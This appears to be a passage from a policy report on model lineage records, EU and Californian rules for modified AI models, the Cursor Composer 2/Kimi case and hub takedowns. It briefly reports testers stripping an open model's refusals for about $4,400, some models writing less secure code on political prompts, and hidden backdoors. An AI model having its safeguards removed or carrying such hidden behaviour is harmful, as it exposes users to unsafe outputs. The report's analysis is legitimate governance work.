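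Comparing weights would take more computation, but checking a declared parent takes far less than searching for an unknown one. Each declared parent needs one comparison, or about 2,900 a day if every new model named one parent. For an adapter, the platform could check only whether it fits the declared parent. The platform should show the result as a label, such as "consistent with the declared parent", rather than make it a condition for publishing, because heavy retraining can make a true parent look unrelated.

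Hubs could go further by making quantised copies of models themselves. Nesbitt notes that Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, builds packages on its own machines from source code that approved contributors upload, so its signature also covers how each package was made. A hub that ran the quantisation could likewise sign a statement linking the copy to an exact parent file. The uploader would choose the model and format but wouldn't have to write any of the lineage record.

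## Can lineage records hold anyone accountable?

Lineage records can't hold anyone accountable on their own. At best, they show who published each model and what it came from. Someone also has to show that one of those people had a duty, that their change caused the harm, and that a court, regulator or platform can impose a remedy. Often there is no duty, because neither EU nor US law requires the typical maker of a derivative to name the parent model.

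### One wrong dose

Suppose a company publishes a root model whose card warns against medical use. A start-up fine-tunes it on medical questions. A hobbyist with a pseudonymous account averages the start-up's model with another user's role-play fine-tune of the same root. A clinic puts the merge into an app for patients. The app tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose of a medicine, and the patient ends up in hospital.

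When many people contribute to a computer system, it is easy for them to shift the blame or for no one to be blamed at all. Scholars call this the "many hands" problem. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that AI supply chains make it harder to isolate and correct failures, partly because participants often depend on people they can't identify.

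Lineage is most useful for identifying who made each change. If the hobbyist listed both parent models and the start-up named the root model, investigators can find every account involved within minutes. They still need the hobbyist's real name, and the clinic doesn't appear in any hub record because it never uploaded anything.

Lineage records bear on duty mainly by showing what each party could have known. The dates in the root model's repository show whether the medical warning was already on the card when the start-up downloaded the weights. If the hobbyist's card left out the warning but linked to the parent models, the clinic could have found the warning by following the links, and would struggle to argue that nobody had warned it. But the clinic's duty to its patients comes from medical law, whatever the model's ancestry, and the hobbyist may not have promised anyone anything.

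To find the cause, investigators could put the same 1,000 dosage questions to every model in the family, along with the patient's own question. The results might look like this:

| Model | Dangerous answers in 1,000 | Patient's question |
|---|---|---|
| Root model | 20 | Correct dose |
| Start-up's medical fine-tune | 8 | Correct dose |
| Role-play fine-tune | 35 | Correct dose |
| Hobbyist's merge | 90 | Ten times too high |

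Here the merged model is more dangerous than either parent, and it is the only one that gets the patient's question wrong. The patient would probably have been unharmed without the merge, but also if the clinic had not chosen to use an untested hobby model, and most people would blame the clinic more. The test can show which change introduced the error, but not how to divide the fault.

To trace the error, investigators also need the exact version of each model and the clinic's settings, and they have to ask each question several times because answers vary. If the other user has deleted the role-play model, investigators can't tell whether the error began there.

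Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to a harm: stopping it (recourse), correcting it (repair), compensating for it (reparation) and preventing it. The clinic can stop the harm by switching off the app. The hobbyist could correct the merge but may not have the money to compensate anyone, so the patient would probably claim against the clinic. Lineage records help most with prevention, because they let someone warn the makers of other models built on the same merge.

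Sheh and Geappen observe that end users tend to carry the most risk and liability, and have the least information and control, before a field has rigorous supply chain rules. The clinic would be in that position if the hobbyist had left the parent models out of the lineage record.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts documentation duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 53, a provider must:

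- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results for regulators
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Act gave the Commission the power to fine providers a year later.

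A provider is exempt from the first two duties if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information on the architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence with a limit based on user numbers doesn't qualify, which seems to exclude Meta's Llama licences because of their 700-million-user clause.

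The exemption spares open developers from producing a lot of documentation, but that documentation is what the maker of a derivative would most want to inherit. According to the Act's preamble, a modifier's duties should cover only the modification, for instance adding details of the new training data to the existing documentation. If the root developer was exempt, that documentation may not exist.

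Most modifiers have no such duties anyway. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission uses a threshold: the modification must take more than one-third of the computing power that went into training the original model. A common estimate of training compute, which the guidelines also use, is:

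operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Google trained Gemma 3 12B on about 12 trillion tokens, which took 6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or about 2.9 × 10²³. If the start-up fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of medical text, it uses about 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/40,000 of the threshold. It would need to train on about 4 trillion tokens to become a provider. The hobbyist's merge involves no training.

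If a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at one-third of a fixed figure, which is 10²⁵ operations if the original has systemic risk and 10²³ if it doesn't. For a 12-billion-weight model without systemic risk, the threshold is about 460 billion tokens, nearly nine times lower than the one for Gemma. A modifier can therefore become a provider with less training when the original model is poorly documented.

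Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the House report discussed below, in which testers cut the refusal rate of an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. If an hour on a fast chip costs $2 and the chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, that sum buys about 3 × 10²¹ operations, a tenth of the lowest fixed threshold. The Commission could still treat such a change as significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative, but a modifier who looked only at the threshold would assume no duty applied.

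Additions that each fall below the threshold can also add up over a long chain. Suppose three makers in a row each add 30% to the compute of the model they started from. The last model has used 1.3³ ≈ 2.2 times the root's compute, so more than half of its training compute was added after the root developer had finished. None of the three makers crosses the threshold when each step is measured separately, so a regulator would need the whole lineage to notice the total increase.

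The threshold is in the guidelines, not the Act, so the Commission can change it without new legislation. The amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned when the rules for high-risk AI systems would apply. Those rules matter more to the clinic, which could count as the provider of a high-risk system if it turned a general chatbot into a medical product.

The patient's best route to compensation may be the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which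 would protect the hobbyist. A company that builds such software into its own product remains liable, so the clinic couldn't defend itself by blaming the merge.

### California's rule on training data

California's AB 2013 covers many more of the people who modify models than the EU guidelines do. Since January 2026, anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, has had to publish a summary of the data they used to train it. The summary includes the datasets' sources, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. The law also applies to substantial modifications, including fine-tuning that materially changes a system's performance.

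The start-up would therefore have to describe its medical questions, however little computing power it used. The hobbyist might have to publish a statement too, though a merge uses no training data. AB 2013 doesn't require the name of the parent model, and a fine-tuner seems to have to describe only its own data. A Californian could read a compliant statement about the medical questions without learning that the model came from Gemma. The law sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would have to rely on more general consumer law.

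Almost no maker of a derivative meets the EU's threshold. California's rule covers large companies and volunteers alike, but it leaves out the fact that connects a derivative to its parent's documentation.

### Composer 2 and Kimi

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes AI coding software, launched a model called Composer 2. Its announcement didn't mention that the model was a derivative. A developer known as Fynn then found an internal model name in responses from Cursor's API. Vibecoded's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* explains that the name contained "kimi-k2p5", which pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The name also contained "rl", for reinforcement learning, and "0317", probably a date.

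Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, said the company had tested Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and found it identical to Kimi's. Du concluded that Composer 2 was almost certainly a fine-tune of Moonshot's model. An identical tokenizer is fairly weak evidence by itself, since a developer can reuse a tokenizer in a model trained from scratch, but together with the internal name it was hard to dismiss.

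Cursor soon confirmed the connection. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the launch post should have mentioned Kimi, and Cursor promised to be clearer about provenance. Moonshot's Kimi account said that Cursor's use was authorised through a commercial partnership arranged by Fireworks AI. The Composer 2 technical report names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor trained the open weights further on code and then applied reinforcement learning. Cursor used the same method for Composer 2.5.

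Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, stressed how much the company had added. In the account in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Kimi's training accounted for about one-quarter of the total computing power, and Cursor's own training for the rest. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the quarter as a share of pretraining. If the base supplied a share *b* of the total compute, the modification used this many times the original amount:

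(1 − *b*) ÷ *b*

For *b* = 0.25 the ratio is 3, which is nine times the EU's one-third threshold. If *b* is only the share of pretraining, the true ratio is higher. Under the guidelines, Cursor would therefore count as the provider of a new general-purpose model if it offered Composer 2 in the EU. This would be useful because the Commission's template for the public training summary calls for the names of any general-purpose models the provider modified. The same calculation supports both Cursor's argument that Composer 2 is largely its own work and users' complaint that it should have named the parent.

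The case also shows that identifying a parent model can achieve little by itself. The public learned the parent's identity from a leaked label rather than a lineage record. Moonshot had the most obvious grounds to object, but it said it had authorised the use. No one had shown that inheriting Kimi's weights harmed a user. The outcome was an admission and a promise, which is better than nothing but depended on one developer noticing the label.

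Cursor also had much less room for denial than Huawei did over Pangu and Qwen, because its own software had printed the parent's name.

### Rules based on a model's origin

The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) used Composer 2 as one of the main examples in a report published on 20 November 2026. In the foreword, they warn that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. They compare this with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove from American networks, and argue that derivatives are far harder to trace than hardware.

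The report makes 12 recommendations. According to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they include a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny mentions a narrow waiver process. The recommendations are not law, but if Congress adopted the ban, contractors would need to know the root model behind every AI product they used.

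Companies often can't tell from their accounts which Chinese models they depend on. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, one of which summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Yet IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It told lawmakers that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of the others almost immediately. An inventory would help a company identify the models that are hard to replace before it faced a deadline.

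A bar would also need to define descent. Composer 2 comes from an American company but started from Chinese weights. The bar would cover it if "Chinese-developed" refers to the root model, but not if it refers to the company that finished the training. Lineage records can show such links, but Congress would have to decide whether the bar covers a merge with one Chinese parent out of five, or an American model that learned from Qwen's answers without containing its weights.

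Origin is also an imperfect stand-in for risk. The committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the chance of sending user data to China, but they are also concerned about how models behave. The report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. Someone would have to test a fine-tune to learn whether it keeps that flaw. In the roughly 20 pages that Bot Mutiny read, the committees didn't accuse the three companies of breaking any law.

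The Trump administration has considered a milder measure. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story from 18 November, says officials discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. The aim would be to discourage the practice without restricting it. Airbnb responded that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses only a limited number of Chinese ones, through approved American providers. It wasn't clear whether the plan would go ahead.

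A rule like this could weaken the records it relies on. If companies lose customers or contracts by naming a Chinese parent model, the rule penalizes honest companies and gives others a reason to leave the field empty. The Indian company Sarvam has already faced a backlash for openly reselling DeepSeek's models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*. Cursor told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", though it had set no timetable. A disclosure rule would need a way to check the answers, but outsiders can test a model with private weights only through its output, which is less reliable.

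### Who bears the cost of a better record?

The best argument for provenance is practical. A company that expects someone to discover the parent model has less reason to hide it, and Cursor's promise suggests that embarrassment can change behaviour even without a penalty. When a fault appears, a record with exact versions lets a developer warn the people who need to know. The record also protects makers from false accusations, since the start-up in the example could show that its own model gave the correct dose.

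But the same record makes careful people the easiest to blame. If the start-up documents every step and the maker of the role-play model documents nothing, a lawyer or journalist will find the start-up first. Volunteers may reasonably conclude that it is safest to say as little as possible. A law could reduce this effect by treating an accurate record as evidence of care and placing the heavier duties on whoever sells a product or offers it to the public.

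Some makers also have good reasons to stay anonymous. A person under a repressive government might publish a fine-tune that answers questions about censored events. Lineage metadata could help identify them, because upload times reveal working hours and the local folder paths that PEFT has written into base_model can include a username. A record of the parent's version, the type of change and the data would be enough for most users, even without the maker's legal name. Signing with a lasting pseudonym would still link a maker's models to each other.

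People who want real names are also right that an injured patient can't sue a pseudonym, but suing a hobbyist would rarely bring the patient much compensation. A real name matters more for deliberate harm, such as a hidden backdoor. In those cases, police or a court can ask the hub for account details, even if the hub doesn't publish everyone's identity. This fails if the account holder gave the hub false information.

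### What hubs can require or remove

A hub has more influence over derivatives than anyone else in the chain, but the law gives it relatively little responsibility for them. The Commission's guidelines treat the developer who uploads a general-purpose model, not the repository that hosts it, as the provider. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service isn't liable for illegal material from its users unless it knows about the material and fails to act promptly. It must let people report such material and tell uploaders why it removed their material, but governments can't require it to monitor everything it hosts.

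Within those limits, a hub can set its own conditions. Besides asking for the parent model, it could require a working contact address and forward messages there without revealing the maker's name. Once a model passed a certain number of downloads, the hub could ask more demanding questions, such as who tested the model and whether the maker intends it for medical or legal advice. Most hobbyists would never see these questions. An uploader whose model suddenly became popular might ignore them, and the hub could then show that they were unanswered.

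With lineage data, one report about a parent can also lead to action on its derivatives. Deleting every descendant would be excessive, because many of them won't have the fault. A graded response would fit the evidence better:

| Relation to a model removed as dangerous | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Exact copy under another account | Remove it if the file hashes match |
| Quantised copy | Hide it until someone has tested it |
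| Adapter | Warn users not to load it with the removed parent |
| Fine-tune or merge | Notify the maker, show a warning and test the most popular first |

The right response also depends on why the hub removed the parent. If it was for malicious code in a pickle file, a fine-tune in a safer format may need no action. If a developer trained the parent to produce illegal images, its fine-tunes deserve much more suspicion. In either case, the makers of fine-tunes need a way to appeal, because suspicion can be mistaken, as it was with the SOLAR models on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

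When a hub removes dangerous weights, it should keep a page with the model's name, file hashes, parents and the reason for removal. Otherwise the removal destroys evidence that investigators need to trace the fault, and the derivatives' base_model entries lead only to an error message. The page could omit the original card if the card was the problem.

Removing a model from a hub doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. In the example, the hub could take down the hobbyist's merge on the day the patient went to hospital, and the clinic's app would continue to give the same answers. The hub could warn the clinic only if it could contact people who had downloaded the model, and asking every downloader for contact details would burden far more people than asking every uploader to name a parent model. An optional subscription to safety notices would be less intrusive, but the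 clinic would still have to sign up and keep its own record of which model it was running.
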